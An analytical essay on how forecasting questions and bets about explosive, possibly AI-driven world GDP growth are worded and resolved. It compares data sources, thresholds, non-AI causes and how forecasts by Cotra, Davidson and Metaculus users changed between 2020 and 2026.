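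A revision of 0.2 points is trivial compared with a 30% threshold, but revisions might be larger in a boom. If they scaled with growth, a revision like the one for 2023 would turn 31% into 29.2%. They might be even larger, since statisticians would have to measure new products and industries as these appeared.

A question therefore needs a rule about which vintage counts. The table applies four possible rules to an invented question, "Did the world economy grow by at least 3.5% in 2025?", using the IMF's main series.

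| Which figure counts | Figure for 2025 | Answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First full edition after the year ends | 3.4% (April 2026) | No | Early errors become permanent |
| A named later edition | 3.5% (October 2026) | Yes | The answer takes longer |
| Any edition | 3.5% at its highest | Yes | One figure that is too high is enough |
| The latest edition when the judge decides | 3.5% so far | Yes | The answer can depend on when the judge looks |

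Accepting any edition favours "yes" because a revision can turn a "no" into a "yes" but never the reverse. The same question about 2023 would have resolved "yes" on the October 2025 figure and stayed "yes" after the IMF cut its estimate to 3.3%. The bet between MacAskill and Moll has a separate rule for close results, which limits this effect.

For distant questions, a named later edition seems the best choice, since another year's wait for better data matters little after twenty. The choice of edition also matters because the IMF's world tables treat the year of publication as a forecast. The October 2042 edition would still give only a projection of 2042 growth, and a rule that accepts any published figure might let that projection settle the question.

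### Accepting several sources

The rules of *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* require a figure from only one credible institution and don't specify a weighting or vintage. In the example of the long American boom, the market could therefore resolve in the fourth year, when the market-rate figures pass 30%, even though the PPP figure is still below 26%.

More sources also mean more chances for an error to push a figure over the line. Suppose true growth is 29%, and each of three institutions publishes a figure with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of one percentage point. Each has about a 16% chance of reporting more than 30%. The chance that at least one does so is:

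1 − 0.84³ ≈ 40%

Requiring two of the three institutions to report more than 30% would lower the chance of a wrong "yes" to 7%. But this rule would also be more likely to miss real explosive growth. If true growth were 31%, it would give a wrong "no" 7% of the time, compared with 0.4% for a rule that accepted any one source.

Real errors aren't independent, because the World Bank, the IMF and the UN all rely largely on the same national accounts. If American statisticians overestimated US GDP, the mistake would probably appear in every world total. Adding sources therefore has less effect than in the example, unless the sources use different weights. Barnett's right to exclude unreliable figures may not help much, because it is hard to reject one reputable institution's estimate just for being higher than another's.

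### When a series changes or stops

Any series a question names today will probably change before the 2040s. World Bank growth data used 2005 dollars in the copy on Land Portal's *GDP growth (annual %)* page, 2010 dollars in the World Bank's *GDP growth (annual %)* glossary, and 2015 dollars in the July 2026 edition. The Bank warns that world growth rates from editions with different base years aren't comparable, because changing the base year changes how much each country counts toward the world total.

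This problem already affects a Metaculus question on world GDP in 2028, which is stated "in trillions of 2010 USD" although the World Bank now uses 2015 dollars. In late 2025, the question had 98 forecasters and a median of $112 trillion. Somebody will have to convert the answer. Comparing a new total in 2015 dollars with an old peak in 2010 dollars would count five years of inflation as growth. Taking the figures for both years from the same edition of the data avoids this error.

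A series could also lose an important country. The IMF normally calculates a group's growth only if it has data for at least 90% of the group by weight. Without American data, it could not meet that threshold for the world even using PPP weights, although it could fill the gap with its own estimates. The World Bank's treatment of Venezuela suggests a worse case for a forecasting question, in which the Bank removes a booming country from the world total because its data have become unreliable, and the published figure misses the boom.

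Naming several sources lets a question resolve even if one of them is discontinued, but the rules can achieve this without letting the highest figure decide the result. For example, they could specify the IMF's PPP series from the October edition two years after the year in question, and the World Bank's PPP series only if the IMF no longer published its own. A question on growth in 2042 would then have to wait for the October 2044 edition. The IMF's archive of complete databases goes back to April 1999, so someone resolving the question later could probably still find the right edition.

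## What besides AI could make a growth question resolve yes?

Even a figure from the right edition of the right series doesn't show what caused the growth. Measured world output could jump because the world was recovering from a disaster, because statisticians had changed how they count output, or because of some technology other than AI. These are all unlikely to push growth past a 30% threshold, and careful question wording can exclude most of them. But world growth has already passed 6% without AI.

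### Recovery from a disaster

Suppose a disaster cuts world output by a fraction d, and output returns to its old level a year later. It grows from 1 − d to 1, so:

growth = 1/(1 − d) − 1 = d/(1 − d)

Setting this equal to 0.3 gives d = 0.3/1.3, or 23.1%. A smaller fall is enough if the economy also makes up the growth it missed. If trend growth is 3% a year, output on trend would be 6.1% above the old peak after two years, so returning to trend makes the rebound larger.

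| Growth threshold | Fall needed if output returns to its old level | Fall needed if output returns to a 3% trend |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5.7% | None (one year without growth is enough) |
| 15% | 13.0% | 7.7% |
| 30% | 23.1% | 18.4% |

The World Bank counts 14 global recessions between 1870 and 2020, defined as periods when output per head fell. The deepest were in 1914, 1930–32 and 1945–46. The Bank puts the fall at 14.5% for 1930–32 and 13.8% for 1945–46, according to The Jakarta Post's *Pandemic drives broadest economic collapse in 150 years* (2020). If the world had recovered all the output lost in the Depression in a single year, growth would have been 17%. The drop in 1946 mostly reflected the return to a peacetime economy, so there was little reason for the lost output to return.

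A fall of 23% would be far worse than either, and the economy would probably need more than a year to recover. If output fell by 25% and took two years to recover, it would grow by about 15% a year. Economies may recover faster from lockdowns than from other shocks, because lockdowns leave factories standing and most workers alive. But by the IMF's figures, output fell only 2.7% in 2020, and returning to the old level accounted for just 2.8 points of the 6.7% growth in 2021.

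That 6.7% would still have been enough for a question about 6% growth in a single year to resolve yes, but not for one that measures growth from the earlier peak.

A rebound alone can't resolve a question yes if the question measures growth against the previous peak in output. Manifold's 30% markets do this, as do Metaculus' questions on the first year above 130% and on a 25% jump around the arrival of AGI. The title of Metaculus' question about human-level AI mentions only growth of at least 30% in any of the 15 years afterwards, so a rebound from a war fought with that AI could count.

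The titles of the doubling questions, including WilliamKiely's, don't mention a peak either, but this matters less because output would have to halve before a return to its old level could double it. Averaging growth over a long period also makes a rebound less likely to resolve a question yes. On Metaculus' question about ten years of 6% growth, one year like 2021 in a decade of otherwise 3% growth would raise the average only to about 3.4%. Output would have to start the decade about 25% below a 3% growth trend for a recovery to that trend to bring the average to 6%.

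Some wording lets a disaster resolve the question without any recovery. Manifold has two markets on whether world GDP will "rise or fall by at least 10%" in a single year. In February 2026, traders gave this a 63% chance within 15 years and a 62% chance within 20, although a longer period can't make it less likely. A pandemic that cut output by 10% would resolve both markets "yes", just as an AI boom would. (Caplan's bet with Karnofsky, unlike his bet with Barnett, also pays out after a collapse, but only a much deeper one.)

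Disasters probably account for a small part of the 63%. World output fell by an average of about 5% a year in 1930–32, so perhaps only 1946 saw a drop of 10%. One such year in 150 implies roughly a 10% chance over 15 years, so most of the traders' probability must come from a boom, or from disasters unlike anything since 1870.

### Changes in the statistics

GDP estimates can also jump when statisticians update their methods. In 2014, Nigeria's statistics office moved the base year of its national accounts from 1990 to 2010 and counted industries, such as telecoms and film, that the old accounts had largely missed. Its estimate of 2013 GDP rose by 89%, to about $510 billion. The extra $240 billion was about 0.3% of world output.

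New price comparisons can have a larger effect because they can change the figures for a very large country. In 2007, the International Comparison Program's survey for 2005 cut the estimate of China's output at PPP by about 40%. China had accounted for about 15% of the world total, so this cut alone lowered the total by about 6%. To raise today's PPP total by 30%, a revision would have to make the estimate of China's output about two and a half times as large.

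Neither change counts as growth if the judge takes both years from the same edition, because statisticians normally revise the earlier years too. Nigeria's economy appears to have boomed only if someone compares the new figure for 2013 with the old one for 2012. The same applies to wider coverage. If statisticians started counting unpaid housework and valued it at 35% of output, the new total would be more than 30% above the old one, but the figures for earlier years would rise as well.

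Comparing a PPP total with a market-rate total would be a worse mistake, and the rules of Manifold's market on 30% growth before 2043 don't forbid it. Metaculus users forecast world GDP in 2025 to be $101 trillion at market rates and $154 trillion at PPP, which is 52% higher. A judge who compared a new PPP total with an old market-rate one would find explosive growth in an ordinary year, though Barnett would surely notice the mistake.

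Manifold's rules also require an adjustment for inflation but don't require fixed exchange rates. If the judge took a total in current dollars and removed only American inflation, a weaker dollar would look like growth. The United States produces about 26% of world output at market rates, so a 10% rise in every other currency would raise the dollar total by 7.4%. Other currencies would have to rise by about 41% to push the total past a 30% threshold, but only by about 8% for a 6% threshold. In 2015, a stronger dollar made the world total in current dollars fall even though real output grew. Real series with fixed exchange rates avoid this problem.

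Accounting can distort a single country's growth much more than the world's. Ireland's statistics office reported real GDP growth of 26% for 2015, largely because multinational companies had moved assets such as patents there. World growth hardly changed, because Ireland produced about 0.4% of world output and much of the recorded activity had only moved from other countries.

A physical measure such as energy use could serve as a check, because new accounting rules can raise measured output without raising fuel consumption. But in November 2025, the median date on Metaculus for world energy consumption to exceed 130% of its earlier peak was August 2073, more than 18 years after the median for output. A question that required both jumps might therefore fail to resolve yes even if there were a real boom.

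### Brain emulation and population growth

Davidson gives explosive growth a 2% chance if AI that can replace human workers doesn't arrive in time. He says this estimate is less stable than his others and that 5–10% could be reasonable.

His other inputs show how little this adds. He puts the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by 2080 at about 45%, and the chance that explosive growth then follows at about 60%:

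with AI: 0.45 × 0.60 = 27%

without AI: 0.55 × 0.02 = 1.1%

Non-AI causes therefore make up about 4% of his total. Using 10% instead of 2% would raise their share to about a sixth. These estimates are for explosive growth that starts before 2100 and lasts more than ten years. A single year of such growth is easier to achieve, but a 2043 deadline leaves much less time for new inventions.

Davidson gives a further 8% chance to a smaller acceleration, in which output per person grows by 5–30% a year for more than 20 years. Multiplying his inputs shows that about seven of those eight points come from scenarios in which AI runs into a bottleneck. So by his estimates, even a lasting rise to 15% annual growth would probably be due to AI.

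His estimate for other causes is low because he attributes the acceleration before 1880 mainly to population growth. To restart that process without AI, some other technology would have to increase the number of minds or make them more capable. The best argument for a higher estimate is that the cause could be something we can't foresee, just as economists in 1600 could hardly have imagined the Industrial Revolution.

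Brain emulation is his clearest candidate. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) describes an emulation as a computer program that replicates a brain in physical detail, including its wiring and activity. If someone could emulate a skilled worker's brain, they could copy the emulation as easily as an AI worker, with the same effect on growth. But Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* calls human-scale emulation within our lifetimes "a monumental task", and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) puts the number of people working on brain emulation at fewer than 500. With so few people in the field, emulation seems unlikely to arrive before AI that can do the same work, unless AI does much of the research.

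Davidson also mentions radical biotechnology, artificial wombs, genetic engineering, and a world in which everyone has as many children as biologically possible. But children take a long time to become workers. If the population grew by 30% a year and people started work at 18, there would be about 111 children for every adult, compared with fewer than two at 6% a year. Either rate of growth would come too late for a question that closes in 2043, because a child born in 2027 turns 18 in 2045.

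Forecasters don't expect anything close to this. *Forecasting Our World in Data*, a summary of Metaculus users' forecasts for 2122, describes a population of 8 or 9 billion, with some chance of 20 billion. Some users expect most reproduction to use artificial wombs by then. Even 20 billion would mean population growth of less than 1% a year.

### What these routes add at each threshold

The record since 1870 allows some rough guesses about a single year of fast growth before 2043 that AI didn't cause.

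| Growth threshold | Chance of a non-AI "yes", year-on-year rule | Chance of a non-AI "yes", peak-relative rule |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 30% | 5% |
| 15% | 2–3% | Under 1% |
| 30% | 1% | Under 1% |

The 30% in the first row comes from 2021, the only year since 1980 in which the IMF's figure exceeded 6%. If such a year occurs once in about 45 years, the chance of another between 2027 and 2042 is 30%. One case is weak evidence for that rate, but it shows that a low threshold needs a peak-relative rule. Even with such a rule, the chance seems to be about 5%. According to *World GDP grows by an order of magnitude in 10 years?*, world output grew by 6.58% in 1964, which was ordinary growth rather than a rebound from a global recession, but growth has been slower since then.

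A question with a 15% growth threshold could resolve yes if world output rebounds after a large fall. Output has fallen far enough for this once in 150 years, in 1946, which implies about a 10% chance of another such fall by 2042. Perhaps a quarter of such falls would reverse within a year, so the chance of a yes from a rebound is about 2.5%. No fall since 1870 has been large enough for a 30% rebound. If a fall that large is half as likely as one like 1946's, the same method gives about a 1% chance for a 30% threshold. If a question measures growth from the previous peak, rebounds don't count, and the only remaining causes besides AI are other new technologies and errors in the statistics.

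Manifold's forecast gives a 45% chance of a 30% jump before 2043. On Metaculus, the forecast is about 15% for the question on Caplan's bet with Barnett, and the question on the first year above 130% implies about 34%. All three are forecasts of peak-relative growth, so almost all of the probability in each must come from AI.

### Should a question require AI to be the cause?

A question can rule out every other cause by requiring that AI cause the growth. For example, Manifold has a market on whether a developed country's GDP will grow by more than 20% "due to AI" by 2030. Its notes suggest leaving the market unresolved and alerting the site's moderators if the cause is disputed, but add that nothing except AI could plausibly raise GDP so much.

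Ireland's 26% growth in 2015 is a counterexample. The market counts any country with more than 2 million people and a score above 0.80 on the Human Development Index, a UN measure of living standards, and Ireland met both conditions. The clause excludes a real source of error in this market. It helps less in questions about world output, which is much harder to distort.

If a question requires the growth to be "due to AI", somebody has to decide what caused it. Suppose world output grows by 32% in a year, and economists agree that it would have grown by 8% without AI. The growth was due to AI if that means AI was necessary for passing 30%, or was the largest cause. It wasn't if AI has to add 30 points by itself, because AI added only 24. Economists would probably not agree on the 8%, either. If brain emulations did some of the work, the judge would also have to decide whether a copied human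 mind counts as AI.

At a 30% threshold, the clause could easily cause more wrong resolutions than it prevents. If there is a 20% chance that an AI boom passes the threshold, and the judge would wrongly refuse to credit AI in one such boom out of ten, the clause produces a wrong "no" 2% of the time. If a peak-relative rule is already in place, the clause prevents a wrong "yes" less than 1% of the time.

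Excluding particular routes by name is usually better. Despite its title, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* doesn't require AI to be the cause, and relies on its peak-relative rule and its arbiter instead. The bet uses output per head, so a fall in population could also make it resolve yes. Output per head would rise by 15% if the population fell by 13% and output stayed the same, but nobody expects that in the United States by 2033.

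The case for a cause clause is stronger at a 6% threshold, where ordinary growth can produce a "yes" even under a peak-relative rule. But the cause is hardest to establish there, because about half the growth would have happened anyway.

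## How did growth-based forecasts change between 2020 and 2026?

The few growth forecasts that kept the same wording moved only a little, and not all in the same direction. Over the same years, the predicted dates for AI capabilities moved earlier by ten years or more, while world growth stayed near 3%. Some forecasters who had defined their forecasts by growth switched to capability milestones, so comparing their later dates with their earlier ones is misleading.

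### Cotra's changing target

In 2020, Cotra's median date for AI that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast was 2050. In 2022, she revised her probabilities for transformative AI to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. The 35% figure was up from 15% in 2020 (her own estimate, as opposed to her model's output) and well above the figure of about 20% that Cold Takes had taken from a survey of AI researchers.

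Cotra's median moved ten years earlier, but her probability that AI would arrive by 2050 rose by only ten percentage points. Most of the change was in the near term, with her probability for 2036 more than doubling. Readers pointed out that her forecast implied only a 20% chance of AI arriving in the 2040s if it hadn't arrived by 2040. Cotra replied that spending on training runs was rising very fast and couldn't keep doing so for decades.

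She revised her forecast mainly because she came to think a less capable model would be enough. In 2020, she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, particularly scientific research. By 2022, she thought the model would only need to automate most of AI research, since that would soon produce AI that could do the rest. If the field was ten years away from an AI scientist, automated researchers that made progress ten times as fast would cut the wait to about one year. She also thought models could learn AI research from short tasks with quick feedback, which would take much less compute.

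The 2022 numbers are only partly a revision of the 2020 forecast, because the milestone also changed. Cotra still called it transformative AI, but it was now further from any growth statistic. A system that automates AI research first has to produce better systems, which then have to change the rest of the economy.

Cotra's later forecasts are for other events. *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue between Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, compares their medians for when AI could do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. In January 2026, Cotra proposed forecasting "self-sufficient AI" instead, meaning AI systems and machines that could keep multiplying if every human died. A month later, she told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that AI would probably beat the best human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s.

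| When Cotra forecast | Event | Her central date |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast | 2050 |
| 2022 | The same in name, but automating most AI research is enough | About 2040 |
| 2023 | AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs | About 2036 |
| Around the start of 2025 | AI multiplies the labour going into AI research by ten | 2031–32 |
| January 2026 | AI could survive and multiply without people | More likely than not by 2036 |
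| February 2026 | AI beats the best experts at all remote work | Early 2030s |

The forecast dates move nearly twenty years earlier, but each row describes a different event. Multiplying research labour by ten is much easier than multiplying world growth by ten. Self-sufficient AI is in some ways harder than either, because it needs robots that can run mines, power stations and chip factories. Cotra clearly expects powerful AI sooner than she used to, but we can't tell from the table how much sooner she expects 30% growth.

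### What the 2020 model got wrong

Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributes the late date mainly to Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. The research institute Epoch AI later estimated 200%. At that rate, the computation needed for a given result halves in under eight months instead of more than two and a half years.

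With hardware and spending included, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. According to the retrospective, AGI would take about twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than the AI of 2020. At a constant growth rate, reaching that level would take 22 years at 3.6-fold a year but 12 years at 10.7-fold, which moves the date from about 2042 to about 2032.

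When John Crox put Epoch AI's newer numbers into Davidson's takeoff model in 2025, its median date moved from 2043 to 2030.

Davidson also changed his target, forecasting the automation of cognitive tasks in his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. The report therefore doesn't update his 2021 estimate of about a 25% chance of explosive growth by 2100.

That estimate should still have risen if he accepted the newer dates. If he raised his 45% chance of sufficiently advanced AI by 2080 to 90%, and kept his 60% chance that explosive growth follows, his estimate would rise from 27% to 54%. To stay at 27%, he would have to halve the chance that growth follows to 30%, and faster algorithms are no reason to do that.

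### Earlier forecasts on Metaculus

Metaculus users answered the same growth questions for years, so their forecasts are easier to compare. The older figures in this table appeared in autumn 2024 beside Barnett's question *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow*. The newer figures come from the questions themselves, including Metaculus' *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020) and WilliamKiely's four-year doubling question.

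| Question | Autumn 2024 | Autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| World output doubles in some four-year period before 2050 | 34% | 43% |
| First year with output above 130% of every earlier year | March 2051 | January 2055 |
| 30% growth in one of the 15 years after human-level AI | 57% | 58% |
| Years from AGI to output 25% above every earlier year | 3.43 | 3.36 |

The 2024 figures come from a second Metaculus address, play.metaculus.com, which may not have shown live forecasts, but the 34% figure there matches the December 2024 forecast on the doubling question.

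In the first two rows, users thought a four-year doubling had become more likely but expected a 30% jump later than before. The delay of nearly four years corresponds to a fall of only about 5 percentage points in the probability of a jump by any given date. In 2025, forecasters spread 25 points of probability over the 19 years before January 2055, or about 1.3 points a year.

Neither change is good evidence of a trend. Beside the eight-year doubling question, Metaculus showed a median date for transformative AI of December 2040 on September 18, 2025. By late October the median was May 2042, although only one more person had made a forecast. By February 2026 it had moved back to May 2040. If the median can move by 17 months in six weeks, a four-year change on a question with fewer forecasters may mean very little.

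Users' forecasts for the century's fastest growth also barely changed between November 2025 and August 2026.

The stable forecasts in the last two rows are more informative. They are about what happens after AGI, and users didn't change their minds about that during a year of new models. If users also expected AI earlier, their dates for explosive growth should have moved earlier too. But the forecasts come from different groups, most of them small.

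### Why the bets don't show a ten-year shift

Barnett's two bets in 2023 had a deadline of 2043, and MacAskill's bet in 2026 has a deadline of 2033. All three have a break-even probability of 20%. The earlier deadline isn't enough to conclude that people now expect explosive growth ten years sooner.

To win, MacAskill needs only a 15% rise in American output per head, while Barnett needs a 30% rise for the whole world. If other countries grew as usual, an American boom just large enough for MacAskill to win would leave Barnett far short of his threshold.

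The new bet's shorter window implies a higher chance per year. Spread evenly, 20% over the 19.5 years of Barnett's bet with Caplan is 1.1% a year, and 20% over the roughly 7.5 years of the new bet is 2.9%. But the bettors are different people, and someone who thought the American event was about 2.6 times as likely as the global one in any given year could have accepted both sets of odds without changing her mind.

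### World growth and AI capabilities since 2020

World growth stayed ordinary after the pandemic. The IMF's latest figures are 3.3% for 2023 and 3.5% for 2025, and it forecasts 3.1% for 2026. Roodman's fitted curve, without its random shocks, gives more than 8% for 2025.

These figures count against extrapolating Roodman's curve, but they barely test Cotra's or Davidson's forecasts, which gave such early growth a low probability. If Davidson had assigned 2 of his 25 percentage points to explosive growth before 2027, six years of ordinary growth would lower his estimate for 2100 only to about 23.5%.

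Forecasters learned much more from measures of AI capabilities. In January 2026, Cotra expected the best model at the end of the year to complete half of the software tasks that take a person 24 hours. In February, a new model reached about 12 hours on the same measure, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. Cotra then raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

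In 2026, other capability forecasts also shifted to earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives new median dates for AI that programs so well that a leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the dates slightly earlier again.

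Capability forecasts haven't always moved in that direction. During 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, moved his median forecast for fully automated AI research from January 2032 to January 2034. In 2026, he moved it earlier. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he expects progress to be faster in 2026 than in 2025, though he had previously expected it to be slower.

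Real-world use has been harder to predict. Around the start of 2025, Cotra noted that AI had improved at programming almost twice as fast as she expected, yet she still had no assistant that could book her flights well enough to be worth using. She had expected too much of AI's practical use, but then underestimated its revenue. She forecast that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach about $17 billion in December 2025, and it reached $30.5 billion.

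That is still only about 0.03% of world output. Her median forecast for December 2026, $110 billion, would be about 0.1%. AI companies' revenue can grow several-fold without visibly affecting world growth, though revenue excludes much of AI's value to its users.

It should soon be possible to test Crox's date of 2030 against growth. In Davidson's median results, world growth is 8.6% five years before AI could do all cognitive work. For a date of 2030, that would be 2025, when growth was 3.5%. But faster progress probably shortens the acceleration. If it does so by as much as a lower compute requirement did in Davidson's tests, growth would reach 8.6% in 2027, for which the IMF expects 3.4%.

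If growth is ordinary in 2027, either the 2030 date is too early or people are adopting AI more slowly than in the model. The second explanation is at least as plausible, since Davidson warned from the start that assuming immediate adoption made his growth figures too high.

### Why forecasters turned to capabilities

One reason is probably the speed of feedback. A forecast about programming can turn out wrong within weeks, as Cotra's did, but AI forecasters have had almost nothing to react to in growth statistics since 2020.

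Cotra gives a different reason. She studies whether AI could take over the world, and AI that killed everyone before it could maintain its own power supply would also destroy itself. Self-sufficiency therefore bears more directly on that danger than growth does, because GDP could boom with people firmly in control or stay flat until a takeover.

She also wanted a milestone that people couldn't redefine as something weaker. On a panel she described to 80,000 Hours, seven of the ten speakers expected AI to be able to do everything humans can by 2030, but eight expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade. When she asked about the tension, some said that AGI more or less existed already.

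Growth is also hard to define. The economist Phil Trammell told Epoch AI that "real GDP is not a quantity", and the choice of prices can change the growth rate enormously when new goods appear. This is a good argument against precise growth thresholds in a boom, but there is little evidence that AI forecasters stopped using them for this reason.

Unlike Cotra's original definition, the definition of self-sufficient AI requires people to be using the technology. A model that could run a chip factory doesn't count if humans still run all the factories. Cotra considers this an advantage. She doubts that regulation or habit would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because its companies already automate as much of their own work as they can. Even if she is right, adoption could take far longer in hospitals and building firms, which also contribute to world output.

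These forecasts still include explosive growth, but as a consequence of the event being forecast instead of its definition. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that by 2050 the world will be as different from today's as today's is from that of hunter-gatherers. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe a plan by Kokotajlo to slow AI down, under which economic growth would still be "roughly doubling every year". This could mean that output doubles every year, which is 100% growth, or that the growth rate does, which would take it from 3% to 48% in four years.

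Other people moved towards growth-based forecasts over the same period. Erdil and Besiroglu published their review in 2023, and in 2026 MacAskill and Moll made their bet and Korinek and colleagues published their scenarios. Those who switched to capabilities were mainly people who study AI risk.

Advances in AI have done little to settle the argument about how much it will raise growth. The host of the 80,000 Hours podcast says informed views of AI's peak effect range from 0.3 extra percentage points of growth a year to growth of 1,000% a year or more. According to Cotra, sceptics point out that people also expected a boom from earlier inventions such as television and computers, but growth in the richest countries stayed at 2%. Believers, she says, think sceptics keep naming bottlenecks, none of which would hold growth anywhere near 2%.

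Cotra suggests looking for evidence that falls between the two kinds of forecast by measuring output in places that already use AI heavily. For instance, if a solar panel factory adopted AI throughout, researchers could check whether it then made panels faster or better. She most wants these measurements for chip design, chip manufacturing and chipmaking equipment, because she expects growth to take off once AI can do all the work of making more AI.

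## How much of the difference between the forecasts comes from wording?

Cotra's dates are hard to compare with each other because the event changed from one forecast to the next. Different people's probabilities of fast growth range from under 3% to well over half, but much of that range comes from wording, because the forecasts use different thresholds, deadlines and regions. Wording explains far less of the disagreement about 30% world growth by 2043, where the probabilities range from 15% to 50%.

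In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts estimated the chance that world GDP would exceed 115% of its earlier peak in some year by 2100, as Hadshar reports. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked 69 economists and several other groups about American growth. Some answers apply only to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

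The table splits each forecast into the eight parts of a growth question. A dash means that the headline wording leaves a part open.

| Forecast | Quantity | Threshold | Base of comparison | Time window | Condition | Cause | Data source | Judge | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | World output | Growth ten times as fast | Recent growth | By 2050 | People use the AI wherever it is profitable | AI | – | – | 50% |
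| Roodman | Real GWP | Above 30% | Year before | One year, by 2043 | His equation is right | Any | Historical estimates | – | 50% |
| Davidson, 2021 | Real GWP | Above 30% | Year before | Sustained, by 2100 | None | AI | – | – | At least 10% (central estimate about 25%) |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Real GWP | Above 30% | Earlier peak | This century | AI can do nearly all human work | AI | Statistics as good as the richest countries' | – | 33–66% |
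| Manifold | Real GWP | Above 30% | Earlier peak | One year before 2043 | None | Any | Any credible institution | Barnett | 45% |
| Metaculus, date question | World real GDP | Above 30% | Earlier peak | One year, by January 2055 | None | Any | – | Metaculus | 50% |
| Metaculus, after human-level AI | World GDP | At least 30% | Year before | One of the next 15 years | Human-level AI | Any | – | Metaculus | 58% |
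| Metaculus, four-year doubling | World output | Doubling | Four years earlier | Before 2050 | None | Any | – | Metaculus | 43% |
| Metaculus, Caplan's bet with Barnett | Real GWP | Above 30% | Earlier peak | By January 1, 2043 | None | Any | – | Caplan, by public statement | 15% |
| Barnett and Caplan's bet | Real GWP | Above 30% | Earlier peak | By January 1, 2043 | Both men are alive | Any | – | – | 20% (break-even) |
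| Karnofsky and Caplan's bet | Real GWP | Four times or half | 2024 level | By the end of 2044 | None | Any | True values, not official ones | Caplan | 16.7% (break-even) |
| MacAskill and Moll's bet | US real GDP per head | At least 15% | Peak at least a year earlier | Any quarter to the end of 2033 | None | Any | BEA | Arbiter, if there is a dispute | 20% (break-even) |
| Tournament, superforecasters | World real GDP | Above 15% | Earlier peak | One year, by 2100 | None | Any | – | – | 2.75% |
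| Tournament, experts | World real GDP | Above 15% | Earlier peak | One year, by 2100 | None | Any | – | – | 19% |
| Economists in Karger and colleagues | US GDP | None | – | Average for 2045–49 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | Any | – | – | None (median growth 3.5%) |

### Five numbers for 30% growth by 2043

Five of these sources cover almost the same event. Roodman's model gives a 50% chance of a year of 30% growth by 2043, and traders on *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* gave 45% in mid-2025. Metaculus' date question implies between 25% and 50%, with 34% as a rough estimate. The break-even probability of Barnett's bet with Caplan is 20%. Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024) implies about 15%.

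The wordings still differ a little, with deadlines up to two years apart. Roodman's 50% covers the years through 2043, Manifold's last year is 2042, and the bet closes before anyone has full figures for 2042. An extra year adds about 3 percentage points at Manifold's prices and about 4 in Roodman's model, so the deadlines could account for 7 points of the difference between the forecasts.

The choice of country weights could add another 3 points, since in the example of a long American boom the PPP series passed 30% growth one year later than the market-rate series. Measuring growth against the year before, as Roodman's model does, adds at most a point for rebounds from disasters. If all these differences pushed the same way, they would explain 11 points of the 35-point gap between Roodman's model and the Metaculus question on the bet. Even this generous estimate leaves more than two thirds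 of the gap unexplained.

One clause in the bet could make the gap larger. Caplan and Barnett agreed to call the bet off if either of them dies. If Metaculus then resolved its question "no", the 15% would include the chance of such a death, and the forecasters' probability of explosive growth would be even lower.

Roodman's number differs from the rest mainly because it assumes that one equation is correct. Davidson's variant of the model gives a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2035 and 50% by 2082, which implies about 17% by 2043 if the probability is spread evenly between those years. Changing the equation therefore lowers the probability of the same event by about 33 points, from 50% to 17%. Someone who trusted both models equally would put the probability at about a third.

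The bet's 20% is only a break-even probability, so it is compatible with both Manifold's 45% and Metaculus' 15%.

Different small groups gave different answers on the forecasting sites, and even Metaculus' two forecasts conflict. In December 2024, the middle half of Metaculus forecasts on the bet question put the chance of explosive growth between 8% and 25%. Forecasters on the date question gave a 25% chance of a jump by December 2035, which matches the top of that range even though the deadline is seven years earlier.

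### One event, two names

The 2022 tournament is a cleaner test because everyone answered the same question at the same time. The experts' forecast of 19% was still about seven times the superforecasters' 2.75%.

A survey after the tournament tested wording more directly, apparently by accident. It included a question about "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as world GDP exceeding 115% of its earlier peak. Another question was about exactly the same jump in GDP by 2100, without the name. The later deadline can only make the event more likely, but every group gave it a lower probability:

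| Group | "Transformative AI" by 2070 | The same jump in GDP by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 78 superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
| 58 experts | 16% | 10% |
| 23 of those experts, who specialised in AI | 15% | 5% |

The name "transformative AI" probably made people think about AI before the economy. The survey offered no reward for accuracy, so some of the inconsistency may come from carelessness. But a forecaster who reads "transformative AI" may picture a different future from one who reads "GDP", even if the definition is identical.

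### Changing one part at a time

Small changes to a question's terms can change a forecast by far more than the five sources for 2043 differ from each other. Metaculus' forecast of the century's highest growth rate, shown beside Barnett's question on 2030, illustrates the effect of the threshold. In November 2025, it implied a 25% chance of a year with growth above 30.1%, a 50% chance of one above 11.2% and a 75% chance of one above 7.2%. Lowering the threshold from about 30% to 11% therefore doubles the probability, even with the same forecasters on the same day.

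At the tournament's 15% threshold, the same Metaculus forecast implies a probability of a bit over 40%, compared with the superforecasters' 2.75%. Rebounds from disasters might add ten percentage points to the Metaculus figure, because the question's title doesn't mention an earlier peak. Metaculus users had also seen three more years of AI progress. Even so, the gap is hard to explain without a large difference in beliefs.

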